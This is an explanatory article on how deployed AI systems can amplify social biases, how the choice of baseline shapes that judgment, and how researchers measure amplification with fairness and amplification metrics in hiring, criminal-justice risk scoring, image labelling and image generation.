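# Bias amplification by deployed AI systems and the role of problem framing

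## What does it mean for an AI system to amplify a bias?

Bias amplification occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system enlarges an existing bias. A bias here is a systematic difference in how a system treats or depicts groups of people that the system's stated purpose does not justify. Employers, hospitals, tax offices, welfare agencies and police forces use AI systems to sort people, and many others use general-purpose models to write text or make pictures. Most of these systems learn from records of what people have done, so old prejudices can pass into them. Researchers have to measure whether a system enlarges, preserves or reduces a prejudice, and the result depends heavily on what they compare the system with.

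Suppose a firm's recruiters have invited 50% of applicants from group A to interviews and 40% from group B, although the two groups are equally able to do the job. The firm then builds a screening model. Its training data, the examples it learns from, are the past applications, each labelled with the recruiter's yes or no. The model gives each new application a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely a recruiter would have been to say yes. The firm interviews everyone who scores above a threshold, say 0.6. Even if the application form doesn't ask which group a person belongs to, the model can get much the same information from schools, postcodes and hobbies.

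If the model picks applicants at the same rates as the recruiters, 50 in 100 from group A and 40 in 100 from group B, it has reproduced their bias. If it still picks 50 from group A but only 30 from group B, it has increased the bias, and only this increase is amplification in the strict sense. The model can also introduce a new bias against people whom the recruiters had treated like everybody else. For example, if the software cannot read foreign school transcripts and treats them as blank, and a blank lowers the score, applicants who went to school abroad will do worse even though no recruiter ever held that against them. One system can do all three at once, to different groups.

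### The choice of baseline

That fall counts as amplification because it is measured against the recruiters' records. Suppose the firm installs the same model at a branch office where the local managers had been inviting 50 in 100 applicants from group A to interview and only 20 in 100 from group B. Those managers' decisions were not in the training data. Applicants from group B at that branch are better off with the model than without it. The model therefore amplifies bias compared with its training data but reduces it compared with the branch managers' earlier decisions.

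The world is another possible baseline. Since the two groups are equally able, a process that tracked ability would invite equal shares of each. A model that copies the recruiters' 50 and 40 is biased by that standard. A model can therefore be quite biased even if it does not amplify the bias in its data.

Whether a model amplifies a bias also depends on how the bias is measured. Suppose 50% of group A and 40% of group B used to get interviews, and a model with fewer slots to fill picks 10% of group A and 6% of group B. The gap has shrunk from ten percentage points to four, but group B's chances relative to group A's have fallen from four-fifths to three-fifths. Formal metrics of amplification are defined differently on such points.

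### Measuring a difference between groups

The example now drops the assumption that the groups are equally able, and the firm gives every applicant a month's trial, invited or not. In the trial, 500 of the 1,000 applicants from group A and 380 of the 1,000 from group B turn out able to do the job. These shares, 50% and 38%, are the groups' base rates. Real firms could rarely run such a trial, so they usually don't learn how the people they rejected would have worked out, just as a bank doesn't learn whether a refused borrower would have repaid. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) discusses this problem under the name "selective labels".

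| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Invited, able to do the job | 400 | 240 |
| Invited, not able | 100 | 60 |
| Not invited, able to do the job | 100 | 140 |
| Not invited, not able | 400 | 560 |
| All applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the system picks, here 50% for group A and 30% for group B. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, or 0.6. Under the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, a ratio of 1, and *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) presents it as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule. The Commission's guidance on the subject may not last, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines had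 gone to the White House for review.

Selection rates don't account for who can do the job. A flawless model would invite exactly the 500 able applicants in one group and the 380 in the other, but its impact ratio would be 0.76, so it would fail demographic parity and trigger the four-fifths warning.

Error rates take ability into account. The false positive rate is the share of people without the quality in question whom the system picks. Of the 500 applicants in group A who cannot do the job, the model picked 100, or 20%; in group B it picked 60 of 620, about 10%. The true positive rate is the share of people with the quality whom the system picks, which was 80% in group A and 63% in group B. Equalized odds, a criterion from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires both rates to match across groups. The firm's model fails this criterion, and an able applicant from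 group B has good reason to complain. The effect of a false positive depends on the setting. In hiring it benefits the applicant, but in a bail hearing it can jail someone who would have committed no crime.

Scores are calibrated across groups if a given score means the same thing in every group. In a simplified version of the model, everyone invited has a score of 0.8 and everyone else has a score of 0.2. Of those invited, 80% are able in both group A (400 of 500) and group B (240 of 300). Of those not invited, 20% are able in both groups. The scores are therefore perfectly calibrated, and a manager who relied on them would have no reason to treat an invited applicant from group B differently from one from group A.

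The same 2,000 decisions therefore pass one test and fail two. Mitchell and colleagues suggest reading this disagreement as a difference in point of view. Error rates group people by their true outcomes, which suits the people being judged. Checks on what a score or decision implies suit the decision-maker, who knows the prediction but not yet the outcome.

### Why the measures conflict

A better engineer could not have made the firm's model pass every test. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why with an identity that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

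$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \cdot (1-FNR)$$

Here *FPR* is the false positive rate and *p* the base rate. *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of picked people who have the quality, and *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the quality whom the system misses. In the table, *PPV* is 80% for both groups. The first fraction is 1 for group A and about 0.61 for group B, because their base rates differ. If the firm keeps *PPV* at 80% and lowers group B's false negative rate to group A's 20%, group B's false positive rate will be about 12%, against 20% for group A. With *PPV* at 80% for both groups, their false negative and false positive rates can both match only if their base rates are equal.

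This result became well known through a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova analysed data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in which the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Both sides' findings were correct, which was possible because these base rates were so far apart.

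Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a more general version for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Scores can be calibrated within each group and also have equal averages across groups, both for people who have the quality being predicted and for people who lack it, only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Coming close to meeting all these conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to any way of assigning scores, including a panel of human judges, so replacing the software with people would not avoid the trade-off. Mitchell and colleagues report that, for yes-or-no outcomes with unequal base rates, demographic parity is incompatible with calibration, and is compatible with equalized odds only if the score is useless as a predictor.

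All this arithmetic takes the base rates as given, which is often its weakest step. If supervisors marked down workers from group B during the trial month, the figure of 380 is too low, and the data have a statistical bias, meaning a systematic mismatch with the world. If the figure is accurate but reflects worse schooling, Mitchell and colleagues call this "societal bias", and better measurement will not remove it. Someone who suspects either problem may reasonably prefer demographic parity, because it does not rely on the recorded outcome.

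### Two accounts of where bias comes from

Fairness measures describe the size of a difference but don't explain its origin. The standard classification of origins comes from Friedman and Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They examined 17 systems from fields such as banking, medicine and law, and reserved the word "biased" for those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups". Under this definition, a random glitch that spoils one applicant's credit record is not bias because, though unfair, it could have happened to anyone. The software fault that steadily degraded the aim of Patriot missiles in the Gulf War was not bias either, because it was systematic but treated no group unfairly.

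Preexisting bias comes from society, an institution or an influential individual, and enters a system with or without anyone's intention. For example, a loan program might mark down applicants from poor neighbourhoods. Such a bias should be visible in the institution before it adopted the system, and changing suppliers is unlikely to remove it. Technical bias comes from the design itself. Friedman and Nissenbaum's main case is the airline booking systems Sabre and Apollo, which in the 1980s ranked flights higher if one carrier flew every leg. A traveller from Phoenix to London who changed planes in New York would see American Airlines' onward flight above a British carrier's, though the change was equally inconvenient. Because the screen showed only a few options at a time, and travel agents made 90% of bookings from the first screen, a small preference in the ranking could have a large effect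 on sales. Technical bias is to be expected even when designers and records are free of prejudice, and inspecting the design can usually reveal it.

Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use. For example, a rule favouring single-carrier trips does no harm among airlines that all fly domestic routes, but becomes unfair once foreign carriers join the system. A system can therefore pass every test before release and become unfair later because its users or their circumstances have changed.

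Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist, helped to set up a Microsoft research laboratory in India and worked on more than 50 projects there. According to Hindi (2026), in *Are we doomed by AI?*, most of them succeeded as research but changed little outside it. Toyama (2011), in *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, concluded that technology multiplies the intent and capacity that people and institutions already have. More technology therefore achieves almost nothing where capacity is close to zero, and makes things worse where intent is bad. It also tends to widen inequalities, since better-off people have more access to the tools, more skill and better connections for exploiting them, and different motives for using them. In Toyama's thought experiment, a university researcher and a poor farmer get the same internet-connected computer and a day to raise money for charity,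 and the researcher would clearly raise more.

For the hiring firm, the thesis implies that the software's effect will depend on the managers who use it. Selection should become fairer if they want it to be fair and employ people able to check that it is, but if they are indifferent, the software should reinforce whatever patterns of selection the firm already had. Toyama's evidence comes mainly from schools, television and rural internet centres, and Toyama concedes that the research on the centres is limited in rigour. None of it concerns models that learn from data, although Toyama has since applied the same "law of amplification" to AI (University of Michigan School of Information, 2023).

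The two accounts differ on the unreadable transcripts. Friedman and Nissenbaum allow for a bias that nobody held before the system existed. In Toyama's view, technology only magnifies human forces, so a defender of that view would have to say that the firm lacked the capacity or the will to check. That may well be true, but if every new fault is treated as a magnified human failing, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the thesis. Toyama's paper leaves open whether the notion of amplification needs adjusting.

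### Where a bias can grow

A bias can grow at several points, starting with the choice of question. Mitchell and colleagues point out that someone chooses a goal, a population and a set of possible actions before any fairness measure is applied. The invented firm asked which applicants its recruiters would have invited, so its system copied the recruiters' habits. To ask who can do the job, the firm would need different records, which would have their own flaws.

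Training can add to bias even when the records are accurate. Chouldechova and Roth (2020), in *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, imagine a majority whose members hire tutors, sit a college entrance test several times and report their best score, and a minority whose members do not. The same score then means different things in the two groups. A single formula chosen to minimise average error will fit the majority because there are more of them, and will be less accurate for the minority.

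A firm can use a general-purpose model without training it, but the firm's instructions can still introduce bias. If a recruiter asks the model for people who would "fit in with a young team", the request includes an age preference, and the model may apply it to every application.

Wider use of a biased system can enlarge the effects of its bias even if no individual decision becomes more biased. A prejudiced recruiter affects only the applicants that recruiter reviews. Friedman and Nissenbaum observed that software is cheap to copy, and that if it becomes the standard in a field, its bias becomes pervasive. An applicant wrongly rejected by one firm's model can apply to other firms, but that is little help if they use the same model.

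Feedback can amplify a bias over time. Police make more arrests where they patrol more, so a model that learns from arrests can send them back to the same streets, as Chouldechova and Roth explain. The hiring firm would run a similar risk if it retrained its model every year on its latest invitations. The next model would then learn from a record in which 30 in 100 invitations went to group B.

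## How is amplification measured?

At its simplest, a measure of amplification is a subtraction. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English language learners, defines it as the gap between groups in a model's predictions minus the gap in the labelled data:

$$BiasAmp = \Delta_{model} - \Delta_{data}$$

The hiring firm's baseline is the month's trial, which showed that 50% of group A and 38% of group B could do the job, a gap of 12 percentage points. The model invited 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 20 points, so it added 8 points to the gap. All 8 points come from its mistakes. In group A it wrongly invited 100 people and wrongly rejected 100, which cancels out, but in group B it wrongly rejected 140 and wrongly invited only 60. *BRIDGE the Gap* traces amplification in scoring to a similar pattern, in which pupils who are not language learners get more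 undeserved high scores and language learners get more undeserved low ones.

Ordinary error rates are a poor measure of bias amplification. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, imagine 40 photographs of women, 30 of whom are painting, and 40 of men, 10 of whom are painting. A classifier labels every man correctly but labels too many or too few of the women as painting. Only labeling too many exaggerates the link between women and painting, yet the difference in accuracy between men and women can be the same in both cases. False positive rates differ between men and women only when the classifier labels too many women as painting, and true positive rates differ only when it labels too few.

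Much of the research on amplification uses photographs like these, because annotators can settle what a picture shows.

### Counting who appears with what

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed the first widely used metric. They worked with two collections of images: imSitu, whose labels give an activity and the person doing it, and COCO, whose labels list everyday objects. Their bias score is a share:

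$$b(o,g) = \frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

Here *c(o,g)* is the number of images in which the activity or object *o* appears with a person of gender *g*. The score for cooking and women is women's share of the cooking images, which was about 67% in the imSitu training data. Zhao and colleagues trained a model to label both the activity and the person's gender. Among the new images it labelled as cooking, it labelled the person as a woman in 84%.

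To get one figure for a whole model, they averaged such changes:

$$\frac{1}{|O|} \sum_{g} \sum_{o:\, b^*(o,g) > 1/|G|} \left[ \tilde{b}(o,g) - b^*(o,g) \right]$$

*b\** is the score in the training data, and *b̃* is the score in the model's predictions. *|O|* is the number of activities or objects, and *|G|* is the number of groups. With two genders, the sum covers only pairings in which one gender has more than half of the images. The average amplification was 0.050 (5.0 percentage points) for activities and 0.036 (3.6 points) for objects. Cooking, at 17 points, was an extreme case, and fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. Where more than 70% of the training data were of one gender, the average rose to 0.072 for activities and 0.081 for objects.

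The metric is convenient because it needs no correct labels for the new images, as long as they resemble the training images. But it works only if the model predicts gender as well as the activity, and it misses amplification when the data are balanced. Suppose a collection shows 50 men and 50 women, with 25 of each cooking, and a model labels 35 of the women and 15 of the men as cooking. Women's share of the cooking images has risen from 50% to 70%, but the score is zero because the sum includes only pairings in which a gender starts with more than half of the activity's images.

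### Guessing gender from the labels

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) avoided both limits by measuring how well a set of labels predicts gender. They trained a second model, called an attacker, to guess a person's gender from the labels alone. The share of correct guesses is the "leakage". In the balanced collection of 100 people, the attacker does no better than 50% with the correct labels. With the model's labels, it can guess "woman" for everyone labelled as cooking and "man" for everyone else, which is right for 35 women and 35 men, or 70%.

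Real models also make random mistakes, which blur whatever the labels reveal. For a fair comparison, Wang and colleagues flipped correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as the model's. Amplification is the difference that remains at that level of accuracy, *a*:

$$\Delta = \lambda_M(a) - \lambda_D(a)$$

Leakage from the model's outputs is $\lambda_M$, and leakage from the deliberately spoiled labels is $\lambda_D$. For a COCO model that recognised objects and did not predict gender, the attacker was right 70.5% of the time on the model's outputs and 60.5% on the spoiled labels, a difference of 10 points. The researchers then reduced the dataset to 3,078 images of men and 3,078 of women, with each object appearing about equally often with both. Leakage from the spoiled labels fell to 52.9%, close to chance, but leakage from a model trained on the smaller dataset was still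 63.2%, again a difference of about 10 points. On imSitu, the difference was 20.5 points before balancing and 21.6 after. Balancing probably did not reduce the difference because the photographs contain unlabelled clues to gender, which the researchers could not balance.

The size of these differences is somewhat uncertain. The attacker used the model's raw scores but only yes-or-no labels for the data, and raw scores can carry more information. A weak attacker also misses some of the information present, so Wang and colleagues treat leakage as a lower bound. When they varied the attacker's design and the amount of data it trained on, the results stayed within two points of each other, except with the simplest design.

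A more basic limitation is that leakage doesn't show the direction of the bias. If the model had labelled 35 men and 15 women as cooking, the attacker would have done just as well. A single figure for all the labels also doesn't show which of them is responsible.

Leakage and counting can also give conflicting results on whether a correction worked. Zhao and colleagues devised a correction that pushes a model's predictions back towards the gender ratios in the training data. On their counting metric, it cut amplification for COCO objects from 0.040 to 0.021. When Wang and colleagues measured the same correction by leakage, amplification rose from 12.85 points to 13.15.

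### Separating the two directions

Counting shares can even make amplification look like a reduction in bias when one group is much larger than the other. The table below uses counts that Wang and Russakovsky devised for two unnamed groups and one unnamed task, labeled here as men, women and cooking. The model identifies everyone's gender correctly.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking, according to the data | 30 | 20 |
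| Not cooking, according to the data | 60 | 10 |
| Cooking, according to the model | 0 | 30 |
| Not cooking, according to the model | 90 | 0 |

A third of the men and two-thirds of the women are cooking, so cooking is associated with being a woman in these data. The model clearly amplifies this association, because it labels every woman and no man as cooking. But men make up 30 of the 50 people cooking, or 0.6, because the collection contains three times as many men as women. Cooking therefore counts as a male activity under the metric of Zhao and colleagues. Men's share of the predicted cooks is 0 out of 30, so the score is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which would mean that the model had greatly reduced the bias.

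Wang and Russakovsky's directional metric is

$$BiasAmp_{\rightarrow} = \frac{1}{|A||T|} \sum_{a,t} \left[ y_{at}\Delta_{at} - (1-y_{at})\Delta_{at} \right]$$

where *|A|* is the number of groups and *|T|* the number of tasks. The switch $y_{at}$ is 1 if group *a* and task *t* occur together more often than they would by chance, that is, if *P(a,t)* is greater than *P(a)P(t)*. Otherwise it is 0. This is the correction for base rates. Men cooking make up 30 of the 120 images, or 0.25. If gender and cooking were unrelated, the figure would be 0.75 × 0.42, or about 0.31, so the switch for men is 0. For women the figures are 0.17 and 0.10, so the switch is 1.

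The term $\Delta_{at}$ is the change from data to predictions, and it has two versions. The group-to-task version takes how often the model assigns the task to members of a group and subtracts how often they do it in the data. For men this is 0 − 1/3, and because their switch is 0, the formula reverses the sign to give +1/3. For women it is 1 − 2/3, or +1/3. The average is +0.33, while the older metric gives −0.6 for the same predictions.

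The task-to-group version compares how often the model assigns a gender to people doing a task with how often those people actually are that gender. In the table it is zero because the model makes no mistakes about gender.

Both problems appeared in the COCO results that Zhao and colleagues had released. Men appeared in 56% of the images with ovens, which is less than their share of all images, about 71%. The older metric still counted ovens as a male object, and it gave a score of −0.10 when the model tied ovens more closely to women. Keyboards show why direction matters. Men's share of keyboard images grew from 70% in the data to 83% in the predictions. This happened because the model labeled 78% of the people pictured with keyboards as men, when 70% were. It predicted keyboards in only 0.20% of the images of men, when 0.32% contained one, so retraining the object detector would not have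 addressed the source of the increase.

Wang and Russakovsky then trained models on images with the people masked. When the people were fully hidden, the older metric nearly doubled, from 0.010 to 0.019, as if hiding them had made the model more biased. The directional scores show that the increase came from task-to-group amplification, which rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model now had to guess gender from the surroundings. Group-to-task amplification fell from about 0.001 to −0.005 because the model had less visual information about the person.

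Wang and Russakovsky question whether a system should guess gender at all. If it does not, task-to-group amplification disappears, and a captioning system can often write "person" instead. They also found that Equalizer, a captioning model built to get gendered words right, sometimes corrected "man" to "woman" but then made new mistakes about the rest of the scene that reflected the woman's gender. Auditors still need to know people's gender to measure group-to-task amplification, and Wang and Russakovsky would prefer that people report it themselves.

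Even a well-designed score can depend on incidental choices, such as the cut-off for classifying someone as a man. The COCO model classified 75.6% of people as men, when 71.2% were. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off until the two figures matched, amplification on the older metric dropped from 0.040 to 0.001, a larger reduction than the purpose-built correction achieved.

Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can produce equally accurate models with quite different biases. Wang and Russakovsky trained each of three well-known network designs five times on photographs of celebrities. The designs ranked consistently on accuracy, but their ranges for amplification overlapped too much to tell which was fairer. They therefore ask researchers to repeat training runs and report confidence intervals. Of 48 recent fairness papers they checked, 25 reported results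 without error bars.

The directional metric can also miss amplification when the data are balanced. In the collection of 50 men and 50 women, gender and cooking are unrelated, so both switches are 0. The model raised the predicted rate of cooking by 0.2 for women and lowered it by 0.2 for men. Because both switches are 0, the formula reverses the sign of each change, and the two cancel to give a score of zero.

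### Predictability in each direction

Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, a paper they last revised in October 2025, combine the attacker with the two directions. Their metric is directional predictability amplification:

$$DPA_{A \to T} = \frac{\Psi_M - \Psi_D}{\Psi_M + \Psi_D}$$

For the group-to-task direction, $\Psi_D$ is how well an attacker can guess the correct task labels from people's groups, and $\Psi_M$ is how well it can guess the model's labels from the same information. The opposite direction swaps the roles of group and task. In the balanced collection, gender predicts the correct labels 50% of the time and the model's labels 70% of the time. The score is 0.2 divided by 1.2, or about 0.17, where the metrics based on counting gave zero. Dividing by the sum keeps the score between −1 and 1. It also makes the result less sensitive to the choice of attacker, according to Nair,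 Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*

A negative predictability score means that the outputs depend less on group than the data did. The score does not show whether a model has reversed the association in the data. Suppose a model given the 120 photographs in the table labels every man as cooking and no woman. Gender predicts its labels perfectly, as it did for the model that labelled only women as cooking, so the predictability score is positive for both. The directional metric gives +0.33 for the original model and −0.67 for the reversed one. Someone worried about a particular stereotype may therefore prefer the directional metric, but should not treat −0.67 as an improvement, because the reversed model labels no woman as cooking.

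None of these formulas works well on free text. Counting is easy when a model chooses from a fixed list of labels, but *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (2022) describes the difficulties of applying label-based metrics to captions. Nair and colleagues give the example of "He has a ball" and "He does not have a ball", which contain the same gender and object. To test what the metrics miss, they assembled human-written captions in which men and women appeared equally often with each object, but with different verbs. Of 50 captions about men and beds, 30 used a form of "lay" and 20 a form of "sit", and for women the numbers were reversed. The measures of bias behind the directional metric and DPA both stayed at 0.5, which indicates no bias. Nair and colleagues' own measure, which uses the whole sentence, gave 0.64, and 0.89 when the split was 45 to 5. Those two figures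 are rough, because the calculation assumes that words other than the object add little, whereas in this test all of the bias was in the verbs.

Extreme skew in the training data can also make a metric unstable. In *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025), the variance of an existing metric for several attributes at once exceeded 850 when the training data were 99% skewed. The paper instead compares predicted with actual shares on the test images only, weighted so that rare groups do not dominate the result.

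Nair and colleagues applied their metric to 13 captioning models, three of which had not been trained on the COCO captions. They decline to call the result amplification for those three. A difference from captions that a model never learned from cannot show that training made anything worse.

### When the baseline does not match

A baseline can mislead even when it comes from a model's own training data. This can happen with image generators because people rarely write prompts the way web captions are written. Researchers usually estimate a generator's bias by producing many images from a prompt and having a person or a classifier count how many fit the biased pattern, as *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) describes. Choosing which training images to compare them with is harder.

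Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this in Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose training images and captions are public. They used four plain prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an" followed by one of 62 occupations, and generated 500 images for each combination. A classifier then judged whether each person looked male or female. Their measure compares distances from an even split:

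$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

*G* is the percentage of women in the generated images for an occupation, and *T* is the percentage in the training images. For "engineer", *T* was about 25% and *G* was only 10%. These are 25 and 40 points below an even split, so amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 points.

The comparison is flawed because the training captions contain information that the prompts leave out. More than half of the captions stated the person's gender. They mentioned it for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones, presumably because writers point out what they find unusual. Among the training images of engineers, 40% showed women when the caption mentioned gender, and 10% did when it didn't. A prompt with only the word "engineer" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, and the share of women in the model's images exactly matched the share in the training images with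 those captions.

Seshadri and colleagues repeated the calculation for all occupations, bringing captions and prompts closer together in steps.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
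| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when the training captions resemble the prompts, and about 95% disappears when the two are identical. The 95% figure somewhat overstates the reduction, because many of those captions state which gender to draw. For captions that don't, amplification was 2.05 points. Using similar captions also removed mismatches in meaning. For example, training images for "president" included the heads of companies and sports clubs, while the generator drew heads of state.

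With similar captions and no gender words, the remaining amplification was statistically indistinguishable from zero for two of the four prompts, but it was still 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of a/an". Small changes in wording mattered a good deal. For example, the generator's portrait photos of attorneys showed mostly men, but its photos of attorneys at work showed mostly women.

A user who types "engineer" still gets nine men for every woman, whichever captions the researchers choose for the comparison. The matched comparison changes only the explanation for that skew. Most of it was already in the part of the training data that such a prompt draws on, and the model added little. Comparing the images with the real workforce would address a different question, as Seshadri and colleagues note.

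### What the scores leave open

All of these metrics measure bias relative to the data, so a model that copied prejudiced labels perfectly would score zero. Wang and Russakovsky show this problem with COMPAS, the tool for scoring defendants. Its directional amplification was close to zero at almost every threshold, but the gap in false positive rates between racial groups was large at every realistic threshold. They recommend amplification metrics for tasks where the labels are correct and the model should match them, such as detecting automated accounts on social media. They advise against relying on these metrics where arrest records are used as a proxy for crime.

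Some tasks have no correct labels, so the researcher has to supply a standard. Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in the missing pronoun in sentences about occupations. For the same outputs, amplification was 0.137 when measured against an even split between "he" and "she", 0.037 against the frequencies in English Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training text, and −0.125 against US labour statistics. Researchers can't use a formula to decide whether a model should reflect the workforce as it is, and the answer may differ between a tool for describing the labour market and one for writing job advertisements.

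The scores also don't measure harm. In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) asked 80 people in the United States which of COCO's 80 objects were stereotypically associated with men or women. Only 13 objects were called stereotypes by more than half of the people asked about them, including handbags for women and ties for men. Nobody gave that answer for 18 objects, including the keyboard, which has been a standard example of gender bias in this research since 2017.

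The researchers then showed people invented search results containing different kinds of error. Errors that reinforced a stereotype, such as an oven wrongly detected in a picture of a woman, upset participants more than neutral errors, and upset women more than men. They had little immediate effect on participants' beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. Some errors that went against a stereotype were also unwelcome. Men tended to find wrongly detected cosmetics more harmful in pictures of men than in pictures of women. An average over all the objects gives an error about a keyboard the same weight as one about an oven.

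## Why would a model exaggerate what was in its data?

A model can exaggerate a pattern even if it has learned the pattern perfectly. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people photographed in kitchens are women, and that a model has to label the gender of someone hidden behind a cupboard door. The kitchen is the only clue, so a well-calibrated model assigns "woman" a probability of 0.6, which matches the data. But if the model has to give one answer and always picks the more likely one, it will label all 100 such people as women, when only about 60 of them are.

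The model could instead pick its answer at random, with a 60% chance of "woman". That would keep the 60 to 40 split, but the model would be right less often. Always answering "woman" is right 60% of the time. A random answer is right if the person and the answer are both female (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) or both male (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), for a total of 52%. Anyone who selects models for accuracy alone will therefore prefer the one that exaggerates.

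*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) applies this arithmetic to an imaginary company that has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants. Its model uses only the applicants' gender, so the best possible score is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man. With a cut-off of 0.5, the company rejects all the women and hires all the men, and the gap grows from 2 percentage points to 100. The past decisions account for 2 of those points and the cut-off for the other 98. A cut-off can also shrink a gap. If the company had hired 60% of one group and 90% of the other, the same rule would accept everyone.

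Real applications contain much more than gender, so scores vary within each group and the jump is usually far smaller. It is largest when many people's scores are close to the cut-off, with one group mostly above it and the other mostly below. Plecko and Bareinboim suggest that regulators treat the two parts of a gap separately. For example, a regulator could allow an employer to pass on a difference that already exists in the outcome but forbid widening it by rounding.

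Rounding may also have contributed to a recent result about COMPAS, the tool for scoring defendants. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) divided the COMPAS scores in 60,789 records into high and low risk, then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict each record's label. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as other people to have a high-risk label in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. The corresponding impact ratio of the high-risk rates fell from 0.48 to 0.38, and for Hispanic people the ratio fell from 0.59 to 0.52.

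The labels in this comparison came from COMPAS, so the result shows what happened when a second model imitated COMPAS. It reveals little about whether COMPAS had amplified the bias in arrest records. Wang and Russakovsky, who used arrest records as their baseline, found almost no amplification. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai attribute the increase to training a model to be accurate about a biased outcome. That may be part of the cause, but a logistic regression produces probabilities, and converting them into "high" or "low" could widen the gap by itself. The comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. The article also gives two cut-offs for high risk, a score of 6 in the main text and 5 in an appendix, and the choice could affect both ratios.

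### Settings that favour typical images

Image generators produce samples and do not have to settle on the likeliest answer, so they could keep the split in their data, but whether they do depends on how the developer sets them up. Most current generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and use a procedure called a sampler to remove it step by step until a picture remains. *How I Met Your Bias* reports experiments in which changing only the sampler's settings, with the same trained model, increased or reduced bias.

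One of these settings is guidance. At each step the model makes one prediction with the requested label and another without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them. Stronger guidance makes the images clearer and closer to the label, but less varied. The researchers trained models on deliberately skewed collections of faces and handwritten digits. With weak guidance and few steps, the images were less biased than the training data, and with strong guidance they were more biased.

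The number of steps had a similar effect. In one collection, 90% of the digits had a background colour that matched the digit. The share of generated digits with the matching colour was below 90% when the sampler took few steps and above 90% when it took many. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% depending on the number of steps, and it kept rising with more steps after image quality had levelled off. They did not estimate the share of men among lawyers in Stable Diffusion's training data, so these figures show that the number of steps affects the share of men, but not whether the model amplified a bias in its data.

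The suggested explanation, still a hypothesis, is that a sampler taking few, large steps makes numerical errors that push some images towards rarer combinations. The researchers had also expected random deviations during sampling to produce more of the rare images, but injecting more noise made the images more biased. Auditors who report a bias figure for an image generator should at least include the sampler settings.

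### Many weak clues

Thresholds and samplers act on what a model has already learned, but errors can also arise during learning. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) studied models that predict one of two classes. They use "bias" more narrowly than usual, to mean that a model predicts a class more often than the class occurs, regardless of which groups of people are involved.

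Some of this overprediction is the price of accuracy. Leino and colleagues consider two classes whose features are independent and normally distributed. The most accurate possible classifier predicts the commoner class with frequency

$$P = 1-(1-p)\,\Phi\!\left(\beta+\tfrac{D}{2}\right)-p\,\Phi\!\left(\beta-\tfrac{D}{2}\right), \qquad \beta=-\frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

*p* is the true share of the more common class, *D* is the distance between the averages of the two classes, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *p* is 75% and the classes are 2 standard deviations apart, the classifier predicts the more common class 79% of the time. If they are only half a standard deviation apart, it predicts that class 99% of the time, because the features contain so little information that the best guess is nearly always the more common class, as in the kitchen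 example.

The other part of the overprediction is avoidable. Developers often train models by gradient descent, which adjusts the weight on each feature in small steps to reduce the model's errors. Leino and colleagues found that, when training data are scarce, this method puts too much weight on features that are only slightly informative. If most of these weak features point towards the same class, the excess weights add up and the model predicts that class too often. In one artificial dataset, the two classes were equally common and each had one strong feature, but 1,000 weak features pointed towards the same class. The trained model predicted that class 24 percentage points too often. The excess weights shrank as the amount of data grew, and a different training algorithm produced little of this bias.

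To test the explanation, the researchers removed the weak features from trained models. On a prostate cancer dataset, overprediction fell from 47 points to 10, and accuracy rose from 53% to 90%. In an image model that predicted whether annotators had called a celebrity "attractive", overprediction fell from 7.7 points to 0.2, with no loss of accuracy. But on a colon cancer dataset, it fell only from 23.1 points to 22.6, so weak features are not always the cause.

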